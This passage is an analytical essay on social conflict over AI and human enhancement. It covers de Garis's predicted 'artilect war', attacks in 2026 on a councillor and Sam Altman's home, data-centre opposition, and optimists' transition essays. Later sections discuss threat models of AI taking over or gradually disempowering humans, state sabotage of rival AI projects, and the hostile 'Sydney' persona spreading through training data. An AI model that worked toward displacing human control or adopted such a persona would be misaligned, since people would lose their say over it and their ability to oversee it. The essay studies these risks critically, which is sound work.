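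Leo's sharpest critics were investors, and at least one of them was a Christian. *Machines Are Tools, Not Persons*, an article in the openly pro-Leo newsletter Letters from Leo, reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen mocked Leo's November 2025 call for Catholic technologists to build with moral discernment. Andreessen replied with a meme, which he later deleted. The article also reports that Peter Thiel accused Leo in June 2026 of "working for the Chinese Communists". Hughes describes Thiel, whose fund backs Nucleus Genomics, as a conservative Christian transhumanist. In lectures in San Francisco in 2025, Thiel suggested that the Antichrist might come to power by promising to protect people from dangerous technology.

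So two Christians hold nearly opposite views on whether slowing technology is a duty or a trap, and each has secular allies. Not all Catholics who work in technology want to slow it. Catholic News Agency reports that at one conference, young Catholic entrepreneurs pitched AI tools to investors, and participants broadly agreed that Catholics should help shape AI's future.

The division over reproductive technology is much closer to the predicted one. In October 2025 the Trump administration announced measures to make IVF cheaper and more widely available, and the American Catholic bishops objected because clinics freeze and destroy embryos. The Southern Baptists had passed a resolution criticizing IVF the year before. Secular critics of embryo selection, such as the fertility doctors who call polygenic testing unproven, do not object to IVF itself, so they and the bishops can oppose the same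 company but want different laws. If couples could one day make hundreds of embryos from blood cells, they would presumably discard nearly all of them, and a religious campaign against this kind of enhancement seems quite likely.

The alliance over AI could also break down if machines began to seem conscious. Leo and Russell can agree that people must stay in control of AI without agreeing on whether it could ever have feelings. A scientist who came to believe that AI systems suffer might want to give them legal protection. The pope would disagree, but some Buddhists would probably support the scientist.

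## Could these divisions end in violence?

The religious campaigners wrote letters, signed statements and gave speeches. Hugo de Garis, who spent much of his career trying to build artificial brains in Japan and China, expected the dispute over superhuman machines to become a war that kills billions of people. His is the most extreme prediction of social conflict, but he also set out the steps that would lead from smarter household robots to war, so we can check how many of them have happened.

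### The artilect war

De Garis first described the conflict in *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), an essay he wrote in May 1989. An artilect, short for artificial intellect, is a machine far more intelligent than people. He worried about artilects that improve themselves by trying random changes and keeping the ones that work. Their builders might give them a moral code, but the code could change too, and people wouldn't be clever enough to foresee the effects. People kill mosquitoes and cattle without much thought, and an artilect short of materials might treat people the same way.

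De Garis expected humanity to split over whether to build artilects, his term for machines with superhuman intelligence. The Cosmists would think people have a duty to begin the next phase of evolution. The Terrans (he called them "Terras" at first) would think the danger to humanity too great. De Garis considered a ban, but thought only a world state could enforce one and doubted that such a state would exist in time. Meanwhile, armies would continue the work for fear that their rivals would build smarter robot soldiers. He also suggested sending the Cosmists to a distant planet to build their artilects there, though he admitted that the artilects might come back.

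By 2008, when he wrote *The Artilect War*, de Garis had added the Cyborgs, who want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. Some Cyborgs hope this will prevent the conflict, since everyone could become an artilect, but de Garis thinks they would bring it closer. The Terrans would see little difference between a heavily modified person and a machine, and would be horrified at the thought of their own children becoming one.

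The paper describes roughly six steps to war:

1. Products with artificial brains get smarter every year, and the industry becomes the world's largest.
2. People start asking whether machines will overtake them, and the debate spreads from specialists to the public.
3. Political parties form around the Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg positions.
4. Opponents assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn or sabotage robot factories.
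5. The Terrans seize the world government in a coup and begin killing Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million.
6. The Cosmists, who saw this coming, fight back with late 21st-century weapons, and billions die.

### Why the Terrans would strike first

The fifth step depends on timing, because the Terrans can defeat the Cosmists only while the Cosmists are still human beings without artilects on their side. If the Terrans wait to find out whether artilects are friendly, it will be too late to act by the time they know. They therefore have to attack before they have proof of any threat, based only on what they expect. (Petr Jedlička calls a social break caused by such expectations a social singularity.) The Cosmists can promise that their machines will be harmless, but nobody could hold them to that promise later, which political scientists call a commitment problem.

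De Garis says the Terrans would rather kill a few million Cosmists than risk billions of lives. In a world of 8 billion people, a strike that killed 5 million would be worthwhile, counting only lives, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points (5 million divided by 8 billion). Anyone who takes the danger seriously would probably expect it to do at least that. But de Garis also says the Cosmists will be ready and billions will die. A war that killed 2 billion would have to lower the chance of extinction by 25 percentage points.

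The Terrans would therefore need to expect a quick victory, which de Garis thinks they won't get. This makes a strike much harder to justify than he suggests. It is still possible, because leaders have started wars on false hopes of quick victory, and a Terran who counted all future generations would go to war for a much smaller reduction in risk.

De Garis's two accounts are also hard to reconcile. In 1989 he argued that a ban would be impossible because there would be no world government. In 2008 he predicted a world government by about the middle of the century, which the Terrans would use to carry out a massacre. A government that powerful could presumably enforce a ban, so the Terrans would do better to campaign for one. De Garis might reply that the Cosmists would build in secret, but then they could also hide from the massacre.

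The United States faced a closing window of this kind in the late 1940s, when it alone had atomic bombs and everyone knew the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. John von Neumann, from whom the word "singularity" comes, was among those who favoured attacking first. The American government had still not attacked when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, though a Soviet bomb was less frightening than an artilect would be.

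### Three wars and a show of hands

De Garis supports his forecast of billions of deaths with a graph of deaths in major wars. It shows 1 million for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War, 50–100 million for the Second, and billions for the artilect war. The last point is the forecast itself, so the graph has data from only three wars.

An exponential curve that rises from 1 million deaths in 1815 to 75 million in 1945 doubles about every 21 years and reaches roughly 9 billion in 2090. But historians usually estimate that the Napoleonic Wars killed several million people. Starting the curve at 5 million lowers the 2090 figure to about 1.5 billion. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion in China, which killed at least 20 million people in the 1850s and 1860s.

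On the steeper curve, a major war in 2025 would have killed about a billion people. The deadliest wars since 1945 have killed a few million each. De Garis could fairly answer that the great powers haven't fought each other directly on that scale since then, and that the long peace may be partly luck. Aaron Clauset, who studies the statistics of war, found in 2018 that the peace would have to last at least another century before chance could be ruled out as the explanation. But the graph isn't needed to show that a war could kill billions, because nuclear weapons might do that now. De Garis needs evidence that people would fight such a war over artilects, and the graph doesn't provide any.

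De Garis's other evidence comes from his lectures, which he ends by asking the audience whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk that they might wipe humanity out. The vote usually falls between 60/40 and 40/60, and he thinks such an even split will make the conflict more bitter. But people who attend a lecture on artilects are hardly typical, and countries often split evenly in elections and referendums without fighting. De Garis also says that most people, like him, are highly ambivalent, and people who feel that way seem unlikely to kill each other over the question. The wider public seems less divided than his audiences. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, the majority against unproven superhuman AI was large enough to have a decent chance of getting a law passed.

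He expected engineers to store one bit of information on each atom by about 2020, so that a handheld machine could flip 10⁴⁰ bits a second, compared with his estimate of 10¹⁶ for a human brain. No such machine exists, but this matters less than it might seem, since people could quarrel over a machine only slightly cleverer than they are.

### The two attacks of April 2026

The first two steps have largely happened, although people argue about chatbots and data centres more than household robots. The third hasn't. Neither big American party is Cosmist or Terran, and *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy* (Abrams, 2026) describes local opposition to data centres as a rare point of agreement between their voters. Still, some of the largest technology companies spent $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months before the 2026 midterm elections, and even more through political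 funds.

Violence came before the parties took up the dispute. Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis. He and his eight-year-old son were inside but unhurt. A note on the doorstep read "No Data Centers". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre that Gibson supported in his district. Wu, in *Shots fired at home of Indiana politician*, reports that residents of Martindale-Brightwood, a historically Black neighbourhood, had protested for months. Local organisers feared more pollution in a place already harmed by a lead facility.

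A neighbourhood group that opposed the data centre condemned the shooting the same day, saying it would not let violence "define this movement", according to Mirror Indy (2026). By October the police had reported no arrest.

The dispute then went back to ordinary politics. WRTV's *Indianapolis councilors to vote on hiding their home addresses* reported that councillors were considering taking their home addresses off public ethics forms. In July the council's president planned to propose a pause on new data centres, according to Hedrick's *Indianapolis Leaders Consider Data Center Halt* (2026). By December opponents were trying to unseat Gibson and other councillors at the next election, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026).

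The second attack came on 10 April, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and set an outside gate on fire. Prosecutors allege that Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw it, then went to OpenAI's headquarters within the hour and threatened to burn it down. He was allegedly carrying a document in which he had written of humanity's "impending extinction" and listed AI executives' names and addresses. He allegedly also wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he had to "lead by example", according to KTVU's *Man accused of Molotov cocktail attack on Sam Altman held*.

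Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty. The state charges, which include attempted murder and attempted arson, carry sentences from 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman’s home pleads not guilty* (2026). He also faces federal charges over explosives and an unregistered firearm, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years respectively. His public defender has called the case "a property crime, at best" and says Moreno-Gama was suffering from acute psychosis.

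In July the court heard that he had a diagnosis that might qualify him for diversion, which means treatment instead of prosecution. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that his lawyers weren't pursuing it and that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August. Press accounts in late October still reported his pleas but no verdict.

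If the prosecutors are right, the attack on Altman was an attempt to kill the head of an AI company out of fear that machines would end humanity, which is very close to de Garis's fourth step. The shooting in Indianapolis is a much weaker match, because Gibson doesn't build artificial brains and the note didn't mention them.

### Who is to blame?

Moreno-Gama had posted on the open Discord server of PauseAI, a group that wants to pause the development of advanced AI until safety measures catch up. PauseAI disavowed the attack and said he wasn't a formal member. Stop AI, a separate group that wants to end that development, said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned and stopped posting when told it would. In Duffy's *The attack on Sam Altman exposed a dark underbelly*, Stop AI says it is committed to non-violence and had removed its co-founders after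 "provocative statements regarding violence" the year before.

Some critics blamed the movement's message. In The Straits Times' *Anxiety, resentment around AI spur violence against tech’s figureheads*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes a newsletter on hostility to AI, said that talk of extinction radicalises vulnerable people. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the rhetoric of those who want to pause or stop AI "out of control".

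Frightening claims may sometimes push unstable people towards violence, but that isn't a good reason to stop making them if they might be true. AI companies' leaders make them too. Altman told a Senate committee that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong". It is reasonable to expect campaigners to rule out violence whenever they describe the danger, and these two groups did.

The AI industry's rhetoric may also contribute to violence. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports that talk of AI as inevitable can make people desperate. Someone who believes both that AI is inevitable and that it will kill everyone thinks politics can't prevent those deaths. De Garis's Terrans believe much the same thing just before they strike.

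### Threats and ballots

Threats have been far more common than attacks. American police took more than 100 calls about threats connected with data centres in about a year, according to a CNN investigation described in ynet's *האמריקאים יוצאים נגד ה-AI*. The calls ranged from hateful graffiti to death threats against councillors, and hardly any led to violence. More than ten were bomb threats at building sites. In Manassas, Virginia, workers fled an Amazon site after someone left a hoax note about pipe bombs. In Troy, Illinois, a man faces criminal charges over a Facebook comment suggesting people "start shooting" those involved in a proposed data centre. He says the authorities took it out of context.

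Even if nobody carries them out, threats can do damage by driving officials out of small-town posts that are already hard to fill. The treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan, resigned in May 2026 and cited death threats, according to The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group.

The most serious alleged plot was only loosely connected to AI. In June the authorities charged five people with conspiring to use drones loaded with explosives to murder spectators and officials at a martial-arts event outside the White House. Miami Herald (2026) reports that data centres were among the suspects' grievances. According to Abrams, one suspect had been in contact with an anti-government group whose concerns included data centres' water use.

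Peaceful opposition is much larger. Data Center Watch, which tracks it, estimated that opponents blocked or delayed $64 billion of American data centre projects between May 2024 and March 2025. Most of these were delayed rather than blocked, so they may still be built. Fortune (2026) reports that Data Center Watch has since found growth in both neighbourhood groups and national campaigns. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, have backed a coalition of 500 groups. In April 2026 Maine's legislature passed a bill to pause most large data centres, and by June fourteen states were considering moratoriums.

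Opponents have also used the ballot box. In 2026 the city of Port Washington, Wisconsin, passed a referendum in response to data centre construction. This is fairly reassuring, because opponents who can win a vote have less reason to turn to violence. It would be less reassuring if companies or higher levels of government found ways to override such votes.

### What turns a grievance into violence

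Many people are angry about AI but very few attack anyone, so anger alone explains little of the violence. Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, a scholar of political violence whose framework Abrams describes, identifies three kinds of grievance that AI creates, concerning the economy, the power of the state and other institutions, and people's social and personal lives. He adds two conditions that make violence more likely: an "accountability gap", where nobody is clearly responsible for a harm, and a "tempo problem", where technology changes much faster than the law can respond.

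A worker who loses her job to software, for example, might blame her employer, the company that sold the software or the laboratory that trained the model. Each can blame another, and a new law might take years. The framework explains well why such a grievance might fester, but it doesn't predict who will turn violent, since millions of people could be in her position.

Mauro Lubrano, who wrote *Stop the Machines*, a book on anti-technology extremism, considers it inaccurate to call attackers lone wolves, because they belong to a "digital ecosystem" even if they have no organisation. He also says that hostility to technology appears in very different ideologies. Ecofascists have used it to justify attacks, and so has a far-left German group that sabotaged a Tesla factory. These differences make a single Terran movement hard to imagine, since anarchists and white supremacists would struggle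 to cooperate on a coup.

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the violence for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. According to Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), McCabe counts both April attacks as terrorism but finds no organisation behind them and no campaign of attackers inspiring one another. Nobody had died. By early September, vandals had also destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped number-plate cameras. This is closer to the sabotage de Garis describes, though the vandals' target was surveillance.

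McCabe worries most that opponents will conclude that peaceful methods can't work. The African National Congress formed an armed wing in 1961, after police had shot protesters at Sharpeville and the South African government had banned the organisation. Americans who oppose AI are nowhere near that position. But The Intercept (2026) reports that police intelligence centres have been watching critics of data centres. Treating a resident who speaks at a zoning meeting as a security risk might help persuade her that the meeting is pointless. McCabe recommends that the authorities look for signs of violence without assuming that peaceful opposition leads to it.

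The sociologist Doug McAdam thinks it is "not unusual" for a movement to produce a radical flank, a minority willing to use more extreme methods. He says history shows that such outbursts can make moderates more credible, because people in power would rather deal with the moderates. If attackers believed this, they might see it as a reason to continue. However, Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared mass non-violent campaigns with and without an armed movement alongside them, and found no general benefit. Violence tended to discourage people from joining the peaceful campaign.

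### How machine-breaking began and ended

The Luddites got as far as de Garis's fourth step two centuries ago. In March 1811 knitters in Nottinghamshire began smashing stocking frames, machines long in use, because employers were using them to make shoddy stockings and cut pay. Trade unions were illegal, and when the knitters asked Parliament to regulate the trade, the House of Lords rejected a bill to do so.

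In Yorkshire, new machines really were replacing skilled cloth finishers, and the violence there was worse. In April 1812 the defenders of one mill fatally shot two attackers, and later that month Luddites murdered another mill owner, William Horsfall. Parliament had already made frame-breaking punishable by death. The government sent around 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and the authorities at York hanged 17 men in January 1813. Machine-breaking recurred for a few years and then died out.

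The Swing Riots began in Kent in August 1830. Farm labourers got much of their winter work from threshing grain by hand, and threshing machines took it away. Labourers across southern and eastern England destroyed hundreds of the machines, burned haystacks and demanded higher wages, often after sending threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". The rioters killed nobody. The courts tried nearly 2,000 people, sent about 500 to Australia and had 19 hanged.

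The labourers lost in court, but many farmers raised wages, at least for a while, and some were slow to bring the machines back. The economists Toke Aidt and Raphaël Franck found that the riots also helped reformers win seats in the 1831 election, which led to the Reform Act of 1832. Most of the labourers had to wait until 1884 for the vote.

Neither movement came close to starting a civil war. Both consisted mainly of workers defending their livelihoods. They had no vote and no legal union, and the state could easily defeat them. Opponents of AI today can vote and organise, and AI had not caused mass unemployment by the end of 2026. If it later did, the threat of violence would probably grow, but machine-breakers would face a state with far better surveillance than the one that hanged Luddites.

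### Are today's opponents Terrans?

People who object to data centres at zoning meetings mostly don't share the fears of de Garis's Terrans. The Terrans fear that artilects will exterminate humanity, that their children will become alien to them, and that the Cosmists are selfishly gambling with everyone's lives. The people at zoning meetings talk about electricity bills, water, noise and pollution. A city can settle many of those complaints by choosing another site or making the company pay, but it can't compromise over human extinction. A resident who loses one vote on a data centre can also try again at the next election, so she doesn't face the Terrans' pressure to strike before it is too late.

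PauseAI and Stop AI are closer to the Terrans in fearing a danger to humanity as a whole, but they reject the Terrans' methods. True Cosmists are rarer. A few people say they would welcome machines as humanity's successors, but AI companies usually say they are building tools to help people, and many of their leaders share the fear of extinction. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how large the risk is and how fast to build AI. Evidence can change people's minds on these questions more easily than on whether humanity should give way to something greater.

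De Garis was much more perceptive about governments. In 1989 he expected military rivalry to keep the research going, and by 2008 he had named the United States and China as the rivals. The Trump administration now defends data centres as essential to staying ahead of China.

De Garis's reasoning about a first strike has also reappeared, with states in place of Terrans. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a country about to fall hopelessly behind a rival in AI would have reason to sabotage the rival's project, starting with cyberattacks and perhaps escalating to bombing data centres. They hope the threat will deter any country from racing for control, as nuclear weapons have deterred attack. But deterrence is risky when neither side can tell how close the other is to superintelligence, because a government that overestimates its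 rival's progress may think it has to strike now. Inspections of large data centres would reduce that danger, and two rival governments could agree to them without the world state that de Garis thought a ban would need.

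## Do optimistic accounts of a smooth transition leave the crises out?

Writers who expect a social crisis often complain that the optimists never mention one. Readers can check this complaint against what the optimists wrote.

Six works cover most of the subject. Kurzweil wrote two of them, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024). Bailey, who was the science correspondent of the libertarian magazine *Reason*, answers Silver and Annas by name in *The Case for Enhancing People* (2011). Altman published a short essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, on his blog in June 2025. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote a hopeful essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, in 2024 and a much more worried one, *The Adolescence of Technology*, in January 2026.

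The table shows which of the three conflicts each work mentions, how the conflict would arise, what the remedy is, and why people would accept it.

| Work | Conflicts mentioned | How they would arise | Remedy | Why people would accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Wealth; the other two briefly | The rich buy first; some people object to changing human nature | Falling prices; people merge with machines | The benefits are too good to refuse |
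| Kurzweil, 2024 | Mainly wealth | Automation removes jobs faster than some workers can adapt | Cheaper goods and a bigger safety net | Welfare spending has grown under both American parties |
| Bailey, 2011 | All three | Unequal access; majorities impose their values; one group looks down on the other | Cheap access, equal laws and toleration | Liberal societies already live this way |
| Altman, 2025 | Wealth | Many kinds of job disappear; a few people might control superintelligence | Cheap access for everyone; new policies he doesn't specify | People adapt, and there is far more to share |
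| Amodei, 2024 | Wealth; enhanced persons in part | The rich get access first; some people refuse; human work loses its value | Markets, public access programmes and science education; no settled answer on income | Voters demand access, and most people adopt useful technology eventually |
| Amodei, 2026 | Wealth; the other two in passing | AI replaces general mental ability, and its owners gain political power | Progressive taxes, philanthropy and better data | The rich would otherwise get a worse tax |

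### Who would agree to share the wealth?

All six works mention conflict over wealth, so optimistic accounts do not leave the crises out entirely. Their weakness is in the last column, where most of the optimists explain why a remedy would be affordable or popular but not why the people who have to pay for it would agree to it.

Altman expects "whole classes of jobs going away", but he also expects the world to get rich so quickly that governments can consider policies they could never afford before. He proposes solving the alignment problem first, so that AI systems reliably do what people want in the long term, and then making superintelligence cheap, widely available and "not too concentrated with any person, company, or country". He doesn't say what would make a company or country give up control that it could keep. He mostly relies on people's ability to adapt, much as Danny Hillis did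 when he reassured Joy over dinner.

Altman was more specific in *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), where he proposed taxing large companies and land and paying the proceeds to every adult American. So he knew about the problem and had a remedy, but left the remedy out of the essay that was meant to describe the transition. *Sam Altman's 'gentle singularity' message to an anxious public*, in the pro-growth newsletter Faster, Please!, treats the essay as an attempt to persuade as well as inform, written by someone with a stake in the subject. Mowshowitz is harsher in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objecting that Altman is reassuring people when the default outcome is clearly not fine.

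In his 2024 essay, Amodei separates access to new technologies from income. He takes seriously the worry that longer lives or drugs that improve thinking will be "only for the rich", but is fairly optimistic about rich countries because he expects markets to lower prices and voters to demand access. He thinks income is the harder problem. He argues that people have already moved from hunting to farming and from feudalism to industry, so they can probably reorganise the economy again, but that nobody has yet described the new arrangement well. He suspects that a universal basic income would be only a small part of it, and says he keeps the discussion short because he has no clear answers.

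Amodei expects AI to produce 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. In a footnote, he writes that this pace is "probably close to the limits of what society can absorb without extreme turbulence". By that reasoning, a smooth transition has very little margin for error, and progress twice as fast as he expects would bring a crisis.

By 2026 Amodei was describing how the crisis might happen. Earlier machines replaced particular skills, so workers could learn others. AI seems to be improving in general ability, going from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and retraining can't do much for someone whose general ability is below the level AI has reached. A graduate who lost an entry-level job in finance, consulting or law could once have tried the other two fields, but the work takes similar abilities, so AI may affect all three together. Amodei fears this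 could create an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

Amodei also worries about how wealthy the richest people could become. John D. Rockefeller's fortune was about 2% of American national income. The same share today would be around $600 billion, and Elon Musk already had more than that when Amodei wrote. Amodei thinks AI could create fortunes well into the trillions. Since democracy ultimately depends on the economy needing the population, he fears that ordinary people could lose their political influence along with their jobs.

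Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends Amodei's essay more for its remedies than its warnings. Amodei wants companies to find new roles for their staff and perhaps keep paying people whose work no longer has economic value. He and his co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth. But he thinks a problem this large needs government action, above all progressive taxation. He warns billionaires that if they don't support a good tax, they will get "a bad version designed by a mob".

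This is the only argument in the table aimed at the people who would pay the tax. It is a good argument as long as the mob can force a tax on them. If the economy stops needing most people, and machines do the policing, billionaires will have less reason to fear a badly designed tax. Amodei's two worries therefore undermine his remedy unless the tax is passed early. He also reports that American policymakers have largely rejected even limits on chip exports and light regulation, because there is so much money in AI. A steep tax would presumably meet more resistance.

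### Can toleration settle the other two conflicts?

Bailey is the only one of these writers who treats religious objections and the status of enhanced people as political problems that need a solution. He proposes the approach that liberal societies already take to religion. Following the philosopher John Rawls, he argues that reasonable people will always disagree about the deepest questions, and that nobody should use the state to force an answer on everyone else. The Amish already decide among themselves which technologies to use, and they accept modern medicine for the genetic diseases that affect their communities. Jehovah's Witnesses could likewise refuse one treatment and Catholics another, while their neighbours used every treatment available.

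Bailey applies the same principle to enhanced people. He argues that political equality never depended on biology, since aristocracy and slavery flourished when nobody was enhanced. People's ideals changed over the last two centuries without any change in their bodies, so he sees no reason why changing their bodies should undo those ideals. This is a strong reply to Annas because it shows that equal rights could survive enhancement, though it doesn't show that they would.

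Bailey's case for affordability is less convincing. If a treatment against ageing cost $15,000 a year, giving it to 80 million older Americans would cost $1.2 trillion a year, or about 9% of the $14 trillion economy of 2011. Bailey cites a projection that the economy will reach $128 trillion by 2077, which would bring the share below 1%. But if most of the extra money belonged to a few people, the government would still have to tax them to pay for everyone else's treatment.

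Toleration also works badly when one side thinks the other is harming a third party. A Catholic who believes an embryo is a person doesn't see discarding it as a neighbour's private choice. Bailey wants the constitution to protect enhancement even from a democratic majority, but taking a question away from voters doesn't end the dispute. The American Supreme Court did this with abortion in 1973, and opponents campaigned for 49 years until the court reversed itself. Bailey also fears that if enhancement makes people much more productive, governments will be tempted to impose it on those who don't want it.

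Superhuman intelligence in machines creates a further difficulty, because an Amish farmer can turn down a memory pill but can't opt out of an economy that machines run. In his 2024 essay, Amodei thinks anti-technology movements have been "more bark than bite" because most people eventually adopt useful things when the choice is individual, while collective political decisions have held back technologies like nuclear power. He finds this hopeful. But superhuman machines need enormous data centres, which need planning permission and electricity, so political decisions could hold them back too.

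Amodei calls people's refusal of new technology "the opt-out problem". He fears a feedback loop in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would help them decide better, and become a "dystopian underclass". He opposes coercing them and hopes that a better understanding of science will help. Better understanding might persuade people who are misinformed, but many of Garreau's Naturals would understand the technology and still think it wrong.

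The other works add little. In 2005 Kurzweil answered religious critics who doubted that a machine could have a mind, and compared the political fight over stem cells to a stone that a stream flows around. He also denied that humans and machines would form separate camps, because people would merge with their technology, but this leaves out anyone who refuses. Altman expects at least some people to "plug in" and many others to live much as before, but does not consider how the two groups would get on. Amodei's 2026 essay has a sentence on whether more intelligent people might become unstable or power-hungry, and another on whether an AI system could invent a religion and convert millions.

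The complaint is mostly fair about religion and enhanced people, with Bailey as the exception. The omission matters less than it might, because religious opponents of superhuman machines have so far mostly campaigned alongside secular ones, and there are still very few enhanced people. It is also unfair to judge every work as a forecast. Amodei says that his 2024 essay describes what could happen if everything goes right, and that he doesn't know whether such a world is realistic. Altman does make a forecast, telling readers that living through the singularity will probably feel "manageable".

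### How people might lose control gradually

Pessimists can leave out social conflict too. Most well-known disaster scenarios involve a sudden takeover by AI, but some newer ones describe a slow loss of human influence in which no person or machine seizes power.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) ask why economies and governments serve people reasonably well. People vote, strike and choose what to buy, but Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to a less visible reason, that these institutions can't function without people. A customer can buy a coffee because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas all find it worthwhile to supply one, and she has the money mainly because she does useful work herself. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending.

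If machines do the work, companies no longer have to attract workers, and households have less to spend, so businesses have less reason to make what households want. Governments have educated their citizens and given them political rights partly because they needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would need its citizens much less.

The same could happen to culture. An ideology that ruins its followers usually dies out with them, which limits the damage it can do. If AI systems could create and spread ideas among themselves, a harmful ideology could keep spreading without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues see a small early example in "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and models from other companies can now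 take on the same personality with a little prompting.

Humans might still live well, with plenty of money but less and less say in what the economy does. In a worse version, AI businesses would price them out of necessities, as Moravec imagined.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a similar process that ends more suddenly. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes a "decisive" catastrophe, which a superintelligence causes in a single event, from an "accumulative" one, in which many lesser harms build up until they pass a threshold. In her "perfect storm" scenario, the harms include manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance, economic disruption and the loss of rights. Each weakens society's ability to deal with the others, until society collapses from a shock it could once have survived.

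### Jedlička's case against the passive public

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences finds both these scenarios implausible because hardly anyone in them fights back. He points out that they describe feedback that makes things worse, such as companies using their profits to buy political influence, but neglect feedback that might slow the process down, such as the public turning against those companies. He blames technological determinism, the assumption that technology develops by its own logic and society has to follow. He prefers the historian Alex Roland's image of technology as something that opens a door but leaves people to decide whether to walk through it.

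His alternative is a list of social mechanisms, each of which could change the course of events. The first is interpretation, meaning that people's response to AI will depend on what they believe it is doing. Similarly, a sound bank can fail if enough customers believe it is about to fail and withdraw their money. Jedlička argues that whom the public blames for a company's layoffs matters more than whether AI really caused them. Goldman Sachs's count of layoffs attributed to AI is therefore more interesting than it seemed, because the attributions may be a fairly good guide to what workers are being told, and so who they will be angry with.

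Beliefs have political effects once people organise around them. Marx predicted a conflict between workers and capitalists, and his prediction helped create both the movements that waged it and the movements that opposed them. Jedlička imagines two similar blocs forming around AI, each giving the other a reason to grow. The "AI-loyalists" would include the industry's owners as well as employees, suppliers and others whose livelihoods depend on it. The "anti-AI radicals" would be people who had lost jobs or independence to AI. He thinks today's threatened workers could organise better than the Luddites did, because many are skilled professionals. American screenwriters showed this in 2023, when they went on strike and won limits on how studios use AI.

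Some decisions are hard to reverse once other people have built on them. Economists call this lock-in. Britain settled a commercial battle over the width of railway tracks with an Act of Parliament in 1846. The United States had more than twenty incompatible widths until the Union's victory in the Civil War helped one of them become the standard. Neither standard had to be technically the best, but changing it later would have meant rebuilding the railways. Jedlička expects the same of early decisions about AI, such as whether companies release their models for anyone to download and what rules they train the models to follow. A protest that changes one of these decisions now could therefore have a much larger effect than the same protest ten years later.

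Countries will also react differently. The European Union has stronger protection for workers, which might reduce the harm from job losses. China's government can restrict both the technology and public discussion of it, while the United States has mostly relied on voluntary standards. Kulveit and colleagues call the loss of human control global and permanent, which suggests that it would happen in the same way everywhere. Jedlička doubts this because of the differences between countries, and thinks scenarios built around an arms race between America and China may be closer to reality. But these differences don't guarantee safety, because if one country gets far enough ahead by replacing people with machines, the others may feel they have to copy it.

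The last mechanisms are psychological. Jedlička cites an experiment by Nozawa and colleagues (2026) in which children became attached within days to robots that offered warmth and touch but couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. More capable machines might inspire stronger attachments, and people who love a machine may well defend its interests. Others will turn against the machines. Psychologists have found that when people feel someone is taking away a freedom they value, they try to get it back, a response called reactance. A teenager whose AI tutor supervises everything she does might come to hate AI, while her brother can't imagine life without his. If enough families divided like this, the dispute could become political even if no one had lost a job.

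### The social singularity

Jedlička thinks society could break sharply with its past before a technological singularity arrives, because people expect one. He calls this a social singularity. Writers on the singularity usually assume that the technology comes first and then transforms society. The term applies only when the reaction is strong enough to redirect how companies and governments develop, use or regulate AI, so protests and delayed permits alone don't qualify.

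A forecast of superhuman intelligence can lead people to prevent what it predicts. Suppose experts say there is an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2030 if governments leave AI companies alone. Voters believe them and elect a government that bans the largest training runs, and superintelligence does not arrive by 2030. The experts look foolish, although they may have been right about what would have happened without the ban. Careful forecasters allow for this. For example, the AI Futures Project's prediction for 2027 applies only if nobody deliberately slows progress by much.

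A forecast defeats itself only if people believe it, dislike what it predicts and can act in time. Otherwise it may help bring about what it predicts. If investors and governments believe that superintelligence is close, investors will pay for more chips and governments will try to build it before their rivals do. Fear of superhuman AI helped motivate the founders of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are now among the companies most likely to build it. So far, forecasts of this kind have probably sped AI up more than they have slowed it down.

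### Is the criticism fair?

Jedlička is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it. They answer "Not necessarily", because each remedy depends on something that AI is also changing. For example, voters could use the state to protect their jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers would use their money to influence both the state and the voters. By Jedlička's own account, Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI-assisted security forces to contain any revolt. People in their scenario do object, but by then the state and companies can ignore them.

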